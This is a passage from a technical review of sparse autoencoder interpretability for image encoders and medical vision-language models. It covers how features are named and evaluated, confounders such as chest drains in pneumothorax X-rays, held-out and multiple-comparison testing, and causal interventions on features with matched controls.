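Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the image representations of two models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using about 910,000 CT and MRI slices. They did not study a VLM that writes or compares text. For each of 100 features per model, MedGemma received five varied images from the feature's top 20, along with details such as scan type, body part and patient demographics, and wrote a description. In a separate run, MedGemma received the same images with five descriptions,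 one of them correct. It ranked the correct description first for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

This test is easier than detection on new images. The judge saw the images that had produced the description, so a description that fitted only those five would still pass. The wrong descriptions belonged to randomly chosen features, so the judge may often have needed only to tell a head scan from an abdominal one. The researchers had also picked the 100 features whose top images most consistently showed the same organs. Their collection covers normal anatomy, so the results don't show whether the method can name a disease.

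Wesp and colleagues then used the names to search for images. A language model chose features whose names fitted a request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, and the search retrieved images with similar features. DINOv3's features led to abdominal CT images, but BiomedParse's led to images of the chest. The test used only one request, so it illustrates how imprecise names can mislead a user but doesn't show how often they do.

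### Choosing the examples to show

A name also depends on which images the namer sees. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, using synthetic faces, cancer tissue slides and satellite images. They too studied image encoders rather than complete VLMs. GPT-4.1 judged the names and also wrote most of them. Showing 24 examples instead of 1 raised the average F1 from 48 to 61 percent on faces, from 64 to 68 on tissue and from 63 to 70 on satellite images. Arranging the images in two grids worked best for faces, while showing them separately worked best for tissue and satellite images.

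For real images, examples from a wider range of firing strengths worked better than the strongest examples alone. On tissue slides, Meissen and colleagues got an F1 of 69.9 percent with examples from above the 40th percentile of a feature's firing strengths, but 63.6 percent with only the most extreme ones. They give the example of a feature for weak staining, which may fire most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but would mislead a namer.

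They also varied the images that they showed for contrast. One option was generated counterfactuals. For these, an image generator draws two versions of the same starting image, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered, so that ideally nothing else differs. The table gives the average F1 in percent:

| Contrast images in the study by Meissen and colleagues | Faces, named by GPT-4.1 | Faces, named by Qwen3 | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
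|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images without the feature | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (better of two methods) | 59.7 | 59.0 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactual images worked better than random images only when GPT-4.1 named features from face images. Meissen and colleagues point out that a generator can remove glasses or a hat from a face, but removing "dense cellular architecture" from a tissue slide means replacing the whole image. Chest X-rays probably contain both kinds of concept, since a pacemaker is a separate object but diffuse lung disease is not. Similar real images did worse than random ones in every case, perhaps because real images that differ only in the target concept are rare.

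The researchers checked the scoring with linear probes for known attributes of the faces. The attributes' true names scored 88.2 percent and the generated names scored 85.2 percent. A correct name can score below 100 percent because a probe's direction doesn't match the attribute perfectly.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, gave the namer text as well as images. They examined 5,000 features of LLaVA-NeXT, a generative VLM. For each feature, the namer received the top five images, with the patches where the feature was inactive blacked out, and each image's question and answer. CLIP then ranked the right name first for the images of 45 percent of features, compared with 15 percent for an earlier method without the text. But these were the same images used for naming. The new method also produced only about 600 names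 for visual or mixed concepts, compared with 1,391 for the earlier method, so CLIP probably had fewer names to choose from.

Features that fire on both images and words can also have two descriptions, one based on the images and one on the words. Lanza and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 249 features. They found that 23 pairs matched under a strict threshold for similarity of meaning and 223 under a loose one. The number of features that represent the same concept in images and text therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

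### When the strongest images mislead

Researchers often look at the patches where a feature fires to see what it responds to. This can be misleading in a transformer, the type of network used in most image encoders. Each patch takes in information from the others, so a feature can fire in one place because of something elsewhere in the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair", which fired most strongly on a patch of background floor in response to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. They inspected 100 features at each layer by hand. At layer 22, near the end of the encoder, about 14 percent fired away from their evidence, while few did in the early layers.

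Han and colleagues trace a feature's strength back through the encoder and score each patch by how much it contributed. To test the scores, they started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original in order of score. The feature recovered its strength faster than when they inserted patches in order of how strongly the feature fired on them. So in an X-ray, a feature that fires outside the lungs may be responding to something inside them, and a feature that fires over an effusion may depend on a device at the edge of the image.

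In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) name features without example images. They give a generative VLM a white image, add one feature's direction to the image encoder's activations at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. To score the answer, they generate images from it and compare the feature's firing on those images and on random photographs. With Gemma 3, this steering method had an AUROC of 0.675, compared with 0.791 for naming from the images on which the feature fires most strongly, with heat maps of its firing, and 0.838 for the two methods combined.

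Steering did avoid the common mistake of naming a background feature after an animal that appears with it. For example, a feature for branches can be named after birds because its top images all show a bird on a branch. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this mistake among the 300 features where the descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in how well they located the feature. In the InternVL3 model, naming from heat maps gave animal names to 125 background features, and steering gave them to none. The combined method still made the mistake 117 times, despite its better average score. Blacking out the patches of the top images where the feature was inactive reduced the number to 19 without any steering. Steering may be harder to use in radiology, because the language model has to know the names of the findings and a white picture is unlike any X-ray.

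A third method uses a decoder network to turn the altered activations back into an image. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raise or lower a feature in the patches where it fires most. The top images for one feature showed birds with pale tails, so it was unclear whether the feature responded to the colour, the pose or flight. When the researchers raised the feature, the tail turned white.

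Gu and colleagues tested how well different kinds of explanation work in specialised fields. GPT-5.6-Terra saw two new images that were similar overall and predicted which one activated the feature more. On birds and cars, it was right 59 to 63 percent of the time with only a written description, where guessing would give 50. With the top images instead, it was right 61 to 67 percent of the time, and adding images with low activation raised this to between 68 and 73. Adding the reconstructions improved accuracy by another 1.1 to 1.8 points. On ImageNet, they helped for one of the two encoders and hurt for the other. Evidently, a written name is a poor substitute for example images, at least when categories are this similar. The reconstructions aren't exact. When the researchers altered single patch features and measured the response, the features moved in the intended direction only 64 percent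 of the time.

### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested features against human annotations in two datasets, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they found the feature whose firing had the highest F1. They also built groups of up to three features, adding at each step the feature that best covered the cases the others had missed, and counted a group as firing if any member fired. This helps if a dictionary has split effusion into left and right effusion. It can't combine a feature for stripes and another for bellies into "striped belly", the researchers' motivating example, because the group would fire on stripes anywhere. Groups matched the annotations better than single features did, but every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on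 the full embeddings.

The researchers then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a plain breast and a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For TopK SAEs trained on birds, a larger dictionary improved the match with the annotations up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, SAEs with better-matching groups were no more likely to respond correctly. A feature's high rank on labelled data is therefore weak evidence that it will respond correctly when only the concept changes.

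Other studies avoid annotations and measure only whether a feature's images resemble one another. The best-known measure is the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Its formula is

MS = sum of aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ over all pairs of images ÷ sum of aₙ × aₘ over all pairs of images

Here aₙ is the feature's strength on image n, rescaled from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate image encoder. Suppose a feature fires on two koalas with strengths 1 and 0.8 and on a car with strength 0.1. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car, the score is about 0.75. The koala pair has the most weight because the feature fires strongly on both images.

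The score agrees fairly well with human judgment. In one study, 71 online participants compared the top images of two units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score for 82.8 percent of 1,000 pairs. Agreement rose from 56.6 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8.

But the score doesn't involve a concept. A feature that fires on repeated scans of one patient would score highly, and one that fires on pneumothorax in very different patients could score lower. The score also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. The study mostly used DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder that may rate most chest X-rays as similar. When Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over whole dictionaries, the averages barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs. They note that its inventors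 designed it for single units, so this result counts against averaging the score, not against every use of it.

### How often specialists checked the names

Most of the people who judged features in these studies were online participants or survey volunteers looking at everyday photographs. Models judged the medical features. *MedSAE* and Wesp and colleagues both used MedGemma, and both describe expert evaluation as future work. Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score the names of tissue-slide features. Salahuddin and colleagues, however, had a radiologist check some of their neuron labels, and the radiologist did not confirm all of them.

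A specialist check can be small. A radiologist could replace the judge in detection scoring and decide whether each name applies to each image. For the 21 names in *MedSAE*, 40 X-rays per name would require 840 yes-or-no decisions, which would take a few hours at ten to fifteen seconds each.

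## Held-out tests and confounders

Even if a radiologist confirms a feature's name on forty X-rays, the feature may not represent that concept. Researchers search thousands of features and keep the best match, so the match may be luck. The feature may also respond to something that tends to accompany the concept, such as the chest tube used to treat a pneumothorax. Testing the feature on new patients from the same hospital will show whether the match was luck, but it won't rule out the chest tube as the explanation, because new patients with a pneumothorax will tend to have chest tubes too.

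### Separate data for each step

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them is related to pneumothorax. A researcher ranks them by AUROC on 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 100 without. If the features are independent and rarely tie, their AUROCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the highest will be about 0.66. On new X-rays, that feature's AUROC would drop to about 0.5. Researchers therefore need one set of data to discover a feature and another to validate it.

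SAE training and causal tests need their own data for similar reasons. A wide dictionary can learn features that fit peculiarities of its training images, and these features will look more informative on those images than on others. In a causal test, researchers choose which features to alter, how strongly, and sometimes which results to report. If they report only the largest effects, those effects will probably be smaller on new data.

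Correlations in the data that a VLM was trained on may not hold for new patients. *MedSAE* used CheXpert to match MedCLIP's features to findings, but MedCLIP had learned partly from CheXpert, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

In medicine, researchers have to split the data by patient, not by image. NIH-CXR14, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. Images of the same patient share the curve of the spine, any pacemaker and often the disease. If some of them are in the discovery set and others in the validation set, a feature that responds to one patient's spine can be mistaken for one that responds to that patient's disease. Pedersen and colleagues split their data by patient identifier for this reason. Fel, Kowal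 and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, kept only one X-ray per patient.

Using one image per patient also makes p-values more trustworthy, because multiple X-rays of the same patient are not independent observations. The hundreds of patches in one X-ray are not independent either. Dependence of this kind also affected the brain-scan results in *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025), which correlated an autoencoder's units with brain regions. Many apparent associations shrank after significance testing, and correcting for the dependence between regions reduced them further.

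### How many features pass by chance

Researchers can also guard against luck by correcting for the size of the search. NIH-CXR14 has labels for 14 findings, so an SAE with 16,384 features gives 16,384 × 14 = 229,376 possible associations. If none of them is real, about 229,376 × 0.05 ≈ 11,500 will still pass a test at p = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

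0.05 ÷ 229,376 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

With this threshold, the chance of accepting even one false association is at most 5 percent. However, rare or faint findings may not have enough X-rays to pass. Separate validation data help because a researcher who takes 20 candidates from the discovery data needs to correct for only 20 tests on the validation data, which raises the threshold to 0.0025.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, then tested 4,285 features against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. Of the 604,185 feature-disease pairs, 4,463 passed the Bonferroni threshold, and 69.3 percent of those also met a less strict criterion in an internal held-out group of 3,667 patients. The rest may still be real associations, because the held-out group was a quarter the size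 of the discovery group, and a real but modest association can fail the criterion in a small sample. The study did not test whether a model relies on these features.

The milder rule was a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false associations among those that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Holland and colleagues used, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts all of them up to the last one that satisfies

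p ≤ 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the same rate with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that keep their correlations with one another but have no connection to the label. A feature passes only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. Of 512 features from a small text-only language model, 129 passed with a 10 percent limit on false discoveries. The guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximated this with a bell curve, which fits poorly when features are zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent carry no relevant signal doesn't follow, because the method doesn't limit how many real features it misses.

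With enough data, even weak associations become statistically significant. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested 479 features of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Chance alone would have made about 24 of them significant, but 385 were. This is not very surprising, since patients near death differ from others in many measurements. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that an association is strong, so it makes sense to require a minimum AUROC as well.

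### A feature that detects the drain

Imagine 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. A drain is visible on 80 of those 100, and on 45 of the 900 others. A feature fires on 90 percent of the X-rays with a drain and on 10 percent of those without one, and it doesn't respond to the pneumothorax at all. On average, this gives:

| Group | X-rays | Feature fires on | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
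| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 45 | 40.5 | 90% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 855 | 85.5 | 10% |
| All with pneumothorax | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All without pneumothorax | 900 | 126 | 14% |

The feature fires on 74 percent of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 14 percent of the others. If we count only whether it fires, its AUROC is (1 + 0.74 − 0.14)/2 = 0.80. The p-value is far below the Bonferroni threshold, and the feature would do about as well on held-out patients from the same hospital. But among X-rays with a chest drain, the feature fires equally often whether or not there is a pneumothorax, and the same is true among X-rays without a drain.

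In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found chest drains on 80 percent of the pneumothorax images in a test set from NIH-CXR14. An image classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. The lower figure matters more to patients, because those without a drain may not have been treated yet. A classifier in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had AUROCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Pedersen and colleagues trained a linear probe on MedCLIP's image encoder and found a smaller gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

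A search for features can easily pick up the same cue. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on RAD-DINO, an image encoder for chest X-rays that is not a VLM. In their training set for diagnosing pneumothorax, every patient with the condition had a drain and no other patient did. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. A language model then rated each feature from 0 to 10 for whether it marked a tube or line, and 24 of the 120 scored at least 8. When the features were rated for whether they marked any cue that is not evidence of a pneumothorax, 38 scored at least 8. Those cues included electrode leads and text along the edge of the image.

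MAIRA-2 also has features whose names mention both pneumothorax and chest tubes. Bouzid and colleagues list one as "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment".

### Comparing like with like

Stratifying means measuring the association separately within each drain group. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups, so the feature fails. The test is weakest in the smallest group, the 20 X-rays that show a pneumothorax without a drain. If a feature fires on 2 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true firing rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent.

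In matching, researchers pair each X-ray that shows the concept with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. Only 45 of the 80 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain can get a partner, so 65 pairs remain, and the feature fires on about 65 percent of the X-rays in each group. Each additional variable, such as the patient's age or position, makes partners harder to find. Researchers can also match on too much. Pairing patients by the amount of air around the lung, for example, would remove the concept itself from the comparison.

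Balancing the data for a confounder can change a conclusion. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant once the data were balanced for chest drains (p > 0.1).

Stratifying and matching both need labels for the confounder, and CheXpert has none for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a classifier to predict drain labels and kept only the X-rays with the most confident predictions. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of just 60 images. Pedersen and colleagues show five problem images from their data, three of which have a visible drain but were automatically labeled "no drain". They selected these images because they stood out, so the sample can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

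Even a modest error rate in the drain labels would distort the test. Suppose a quarter of the drains in the invented example are unlabeled. Twenty pneumothorax X-rays with a drain then end up in the "no drain" group. In that group, the feature fires on 50 percent of the X-rays with a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of the rest. A feature that responds only to drains would therefore seem to detect untreated pneumothorax.

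Hard negatives are cases that lack the concept but have the things that usually accompany it, such as an X-ray that shows a drain but no pneumothorax. A few dozen that a radiologist has checked may be more useful than thousands of automatic labels. The test set of Fel and colleagues has 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. A linear classifier trained on their confounded data was right for 33.3 percent of patients in its worst group, compared with 56.0 percent when trained on balanced data. Each patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the test set can reveal large failures but not subtle ones.

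A within-class contrast uses only cases that show the concept. Among patients who have both a pneumothorax and a drain, a pneumothorax feature might fire more strongly when the collapse is larger, while a drain feature should fire about equally on all of them.

Shuffling the labels shows how well the whole search can score by luck. The researcher randomly reassigns the pneumothorax labels among patients, repeats the search and records the best score, several hundred times. A feature that detects pneumothorax should beat nearly all of these scores, but so would the drain feature, because the shuffling also breaks the link between pneumothorax and drains. Shuffling only within each drain group keeps that link, and the drain feature then scores no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

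Researchers can also shuffle the pairing between features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between separately trained SAEs for image encoders and tested whether the effect of removing one feature carried over to its partner. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs passed. When the researchers shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

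A confounder that nobody has thought of remains a problem. Researchers who matched only for drains would have missed the electrode leads and the printed text. Data from another hospital can help if those cues are associated with different diseases there.

### A protocol from neutrino physics

The most explicit protocol for these tests appears to be the one that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues applied to their neutrino network, which is not multimodal. They divided one million simulated events into five sets with no overlap:

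- 75 percent to train the SAE
- 10 percent to check its reconstructions
- 7 percent to discover candidate features
- 6 percent to validate them
- 2 percent for causal tests

The researchers chose the size and sparsity of the dictionary without using any concept labels, so they could not tune it to produce the features they hoped for. They also fixed the thresholds before each held-out evaluation. To become a primary candidate, a feature needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery data and had to hold up in every matched comparison the data allowed. They then tested the candidates on the validation data without reselecting features or adjusting anything.

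They matched events on five nuisance variables: the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness), the number of pulses not flagged as possible noise, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The table shows four of the features they considered for clean events, which have few flagged pulses. All the figures come from the discovery data.

| Feature | AUROC | Enrichment, top 1 percent | Lowest AUROC after matching | Decision |
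|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 640 | 0.913 | 15.4 | 0.818 | Primary candidate |
| 1006 | 0.698 | 14.9 | 0.699 | Secondary candidate |
| 751 | 0.631 | 6.1 | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.601 | 15.2 | 0.510 | Rejected |

Researchers often name features by examining only the events on which they fire most strongly. Features 640, 1006 and 946 look about equally good by that method, but feature 946 was hardly better than chance after matching.

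On the validation data, feature 640 had an AUROC of 0.911, almost the same as before. Both sets contained tens of thousands of events, so luck had contributed very little. Matching lowered the AUROC to 0.787, but the drop is not an exact measure of confounding, because matching also changes which events are compared. For feature 1006, matching raised the validation AUROC from 0.694 to 0.837.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues changed the name of feature 640 after a within-class contrast. Among clean events only, it separated bright ones from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.821, so they describe it as a feature for bright, clean events rather than for clean events in general. In another search, 207 features had an average activation that rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's angle to the vertical, but none passed the matched tests.

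The protocol has two gaps. Clean and noisy events differ so consistently in their number of unflagged pulses that matching on this number left no usable pairs for a feature that fires on noisy events. The AUROC threshold also makes narrow features less likely to pass, and a wide dictionary for chest X-rays may have many of them.

For the causal test, the researchers removed feature 640 and measured the change in the network's direction estimate. Their rule required the error to rise by at least 0.05 degrees on bright, clean events, and by clearly more than it did after removing 20 control features with similar firing rates. The rise also had to be specific to those events. The error rose by 0.034 degrees, which was too small and too close to the controls' average, so the feature failed. The concept could have been spread over many features, so they also removed 194 features that tended to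 fire less as events got noisier. The error fell slightly, by 0.02 degrees.

Removing feature 640 did raise the network's estimate of its own error, which is its second output, by roughly a third, far more than removing the matched controls did. This makes the result for the direction estimate more credible, because the same intervention at the same layer was evidently strong enough to change an output.

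### Mass and calcification features in Mammo-CLIP

No medical study discussed so far applied all of these controls. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) examined the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, the contrastive VLM whose neurons Salahuddin and colleagues labelled. A classifier made predictions from the image alone, without the text encoder. The data were about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with labels and marked regions for masses and for suspicious calcifications, which are small mineral deposits that can indicate cancer. Nakka trained an SAE with 16,384 features on patch activations from the last layer of a Mammo-CLIP model fine-tuned to detect calcification, then used the same SAE for masses and for the model without fine-tuning. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the AUROC by less than 2 percent in each case.

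To find features for a concept, Nakka averaged each feature's strength over every patch of the training images that show the concept, then took the features with the highest averages. This ranking ignores images without the concept. A feature that averages 5 on images both with and without calcification would rank above one that averages 3 on images with it and 0 on the rest. This seems to have happened with feature 15699, which is among the top ten for calcification but responds to the background and stays active whether or not calcification is present. Ranking features by the difference between their means on the two sets of images would probably have excluded it.

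Judging by the heat maps, seven of the top ten calcification features fired strongly inside the marked regions. Nakka describes the overlap for masses as weak, but in the same study's measurements it was higher for masses than for calcifications. Nakka drew boxes around the strongest 5 percent of each heat map and scored their overlap with the marked regions, with 1 as a perfect score. In the fine-tuned models, the ten mass features averaged 0.17 and the ten calcification features 0.11, possibly because the marked masses are larger and so easier to overlap. Neither average is high, and three of the mass features scored zero.

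Without fine-tuning, both averages were about 0.03. Nakka takes the improvement as a sign that fine-tuning makes the model attend to clinically relevant regions. That may be right, but the SAE was trained on a fine-tuned model, so it probably describes fine-tuned activations better.

The features are still candidates because Nakka selected them on the training images and does not report testing them individually on held-out patients. The study also has no shuffled-label control and no matching for breast density, scanner or other findings, so a feature that responds to dense tissue could rank highly for either concept. Nakka could have used the existing labels to find images that show a mass but no calcification, and used those as hard negatives for the calcification features.

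Nakka's claims that the background feature is a confounder and that the model partly relies on it are not well supported. A confounder must be more common when the concept is present, as drains are with pneumothorax, but this feature was active both with and without the concept. The interventions also altered whole groups, made up of the top features for images with the concept and the top features for images without it, and never removed this feature separately. Keeping as few as ten features nearly preserved the classifier's AUROC in several cases, and removing more than ten made it fall sharply. But the ranking favours features that are always active, and removing those can damage an activation regardless of what they represent, as Batra and colleagues found with their frequently firing features. Removing an equal number of other features with similar strengths would have tested this explanation,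 but Nakka reports no such control.

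## Removing or altering a feature inside the model

A causal test of one feature has to change that feature and leave the rest of the activation as it was. It also needs a control that measures the effect of a comparable change not aimed at that feature. Nakka removed whole groups of features without a control.

### The basic procedure

1. Run the model on an image up to the chosen layer and save the activation x.
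2. Encode x with the SAE to get the strengths h, and decode them to get the reconstruction x̂.
3. Keep the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
4. Change the strength of one feature, number j, from hⱼ to a new value hⱼ′.
5. Decode the changed strengths and add the error back.
6. Put the result in place of x, let the model run on, and compare its output with the original one.

The decoder only adds up directions, so everything except feature j cancels, and steps 2 to 5 reduce to

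x′ = x + (hⱼ′ − hⱼ)dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's direction.

Suppose an X-ray model has activations of only two numbers. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and fires with strength 2. Feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and fires with strength 1. The SAE's error is (0.1, −0.1), and its bias b is zero. The activation is then

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, −0.1) = (2.7, 0.7)

The rest of the model computes a score for pneumothorax by multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by −0.5 and adding the results, which gives 2.7 − 0.35 = 2.35. Setting feature 1 to zero leaves (0.7, 0.7) and a score of 0.35, lowering it by 2.0. Setting feature 2 to zero leaves (2.1, −0.1) and a score of 2.15, lowering it by 0.2.

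Leaving out the error lowers the score by 0.15 even when no feature is changed. If a researcher removed feature 2 and forgot to add the error back, the score would fall by 0.35, and more than 40 percent of that fall would come from leaving out the error.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake another way, by leaving the error out of both runs and comparing the reconstruction with and without the feature. In the example this also gives 0.2. In a real network the two methods can differ, because later layers are not linear and may respond differently to a reconstructed activation. Adding the error back tests the model as it normally runs. However, if the SAE failed to capture part of the concept, that part stays in the model as part of the error, and the test will understate how much the model relies on the concept.

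An image encoder has an activation for every patch, so the researcher must also choose where to intervene. Removing a feature from all patches tests whether the model uses it at all, while removing it only from patches over the lung's edge tests a hypothesis about location. In a generative VLM, the researcher can also intervene on the text tokens. Feature removal doesn't require a multimodal model, and it would work equally well on the vision-only aircraft classifier that Sharma (2026) trained an SAE for in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*.

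### Four ways to change a feature

Ablation sets the strength to zero:

x′ = x − hⱼdⱼ

Setting a feature to zero tests whether the model's output on an image depends on the amount of the feature that the SAE found there. But zero is not always a neutral value. If a feature fires on the ribs in every chest X-ray, setting it to zero creates an activation unlike any that the later layers have received. Setting it to its average over X-rays without the concept being tested is less disruptive.

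Projection removes everything that lies along the feature's direction, whatever put it there. For a direction of length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · dⱼ)dⱼ

where x · dⱼ is how far the activation reaches along the direction. This answers whether the output needs anything along that direction, which is a broader question than whether it needs the feature. Other features overlap with the direction, and so does the error. In the example, projecting out feature 2's direction lowers the score by 0.44, more than twice as much as ablation does. Even if feature 2 were silent, projection would still lower the score by 0.24, because feature 1 reaches partly along the same direction. On the other hand, projection needs no SAE encoder, so it also works with the direction of a linear probe or a concept activation vector.

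Rescaling multiplies the strength by a number α:

x′ = x + (α − 1)hⱼdⱼ

Multiplying a feature's activation by α ablates the feature when α = 0 and changes nothing when α = 1. Trying several values shows whether the output follows the feature's strength, as in a dose-response test of a drug. If halving and doubling the feature both lower the pneumothorax score, the change may simply be disturbing the model. Raising the activation far above its natural range amounts to steering, which researchers often use to change what a model writes.

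The last method copies a strength from another input:

x′ = x + (hⱼ* − hⱼ)dⱼ

Here hⱼ* is the feature's strength on the other input. Copying it measures how much of the difference between the two outputs comes from this feature. Suppose a second X-ray has a score of 0.45 and activates feature 1 with strength 0.5. Copying that strength into the first X-ray lowers its score by 1.5, from 2.35 to 0.85, so the feature accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 points between them. An advantage of copied strengths is that a real image produced them. For patch activations, the images need to be aligned first, because the same position may show the heart in one patient and the lung in another.

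RAVEL, a test for language models that Hoang and colleagues use, applies this method to facts about cities. A researcher copies features from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris. If those features encode only the country, the model should complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "Japan" but still give French as the language of Paris. An equivalent test in radiology would copy effusion features from one patient's image to another's and check that the model's answer about a pacemaker stays the same.

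The table compares the first three methods on the example:

| Change to the activation | Effect on score, feature 1 | Effect on score, feature 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ablation | −2.00 | −0.20 |
| Projection | −2.70 | −0.44 |
| Rescaling with α = 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

### Choosing the controls

The usual control is to remove random features from the same dictionary. This control is weaker than it sounds because most features are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. In the dictionaries that Batra and colleagues used, 50 of about 32,000 features fire on each token, so a random feature has roughly a one in 640 chance of being active on a given token, if all features fire equally often. Removing almost any active feature would have a larger effect than removing a random one.

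Matched controls fix this by using features with a similar firing rate and strength. The match should be on the test images, not on the whole archive. A scoliosis feature may fire on as many X-rays overall as a pneumothorax feature, but if it doesn't fire on the X-rays that show a pneumothorax, removing it there has no effect.

Researchers can also make every change the same size. In the example, ablating feature 1 moves the activation by a distance of 2, while ablating feature 2 moves it by only 1. Moving it by 2 against feature 2's direction lowers the score by 0.4, so for changes of equal size, feature 1 matters five times as much as feature 2, rather than ten times as plain ablation suggests.

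Some researchers compare a feature with random directions of equal length instead of with other features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the directions the model uses. If the output were a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, a typical random direction would have about 1/64 of the largest effect possible for its length, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. A feature can therefore easily have a larger effect than a random direction, so other active features make a harder and more informative comparison.

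Testing the model on an unrelated task shows whether the intervention has damaged it more generally. If removing a pneumothorax feature also makes the model worse at recognising pacemakers, the result is weak evidence about how it recognises pneumothorax. The unrelated task should have the same format as the main one and be about equally difficult. If the model is very confident in its pacemaker answers, its accuracy may not fall even if the intervention has done some harm.

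When testing a medical hypothesis, the most useful control may be a feature for something that usually accompanies the concept, such as a chest drain in the case of pneumothorax. Removing the two features separately, on the same X-rays, would show which one the model's diagnosis depends on more.

### Judging the size and specificity of an effect

A change in the model's score or probability is more informative than a change in its final answer, because whether the answer flips depends heavily on how close the image was to the decision boundary. Suppose the example model reports a pneumothorax whenever its score is above zero. Ablating feature 1 removes 85 percent of the score, but the remaining 0.35 is still positive, so the answer doesn't change. On another X-ray with a score of only 0.1, ablating feature 2 would reverse the answer even though it changes the score by only a tenth as much.

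Researchers can then rank the target feature's effect among those of the matched controls. If the target is no different from the m controls, the probability that its effect is the largest by chance is 1/(m + 1). This is about 0.048 with 20 controls, and reaching 0.01 requires 99. As with correlations, testing many features requires a stricter threshold, and researchers should average the effects by patient, not by patch.

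One simple measure of specificity subtracts both kinds of control:

specific effect = (target − controls, on the concept) − (target − controls, on the unrelated task)

Suppose removing a feature lowers accuracy by 12 points on pneumothorax questions and 3 on pacemaker questions, and removing matched controls lowers it by 2 points on each. The specific effect is (12 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 9 points.

A feature can causally affect the output in different ways on different inputs, and an average can hide much of this variation. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, a text-only language model, each in many different contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features associated with facts had more orderly effects than features associated with operations such as copying a word, but even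 the fact features' effects usually spanned several directions. A pneumothorax feature might similarly raise the probability of "pneumothorax" in one patient's report and of "chest tube" in another's.

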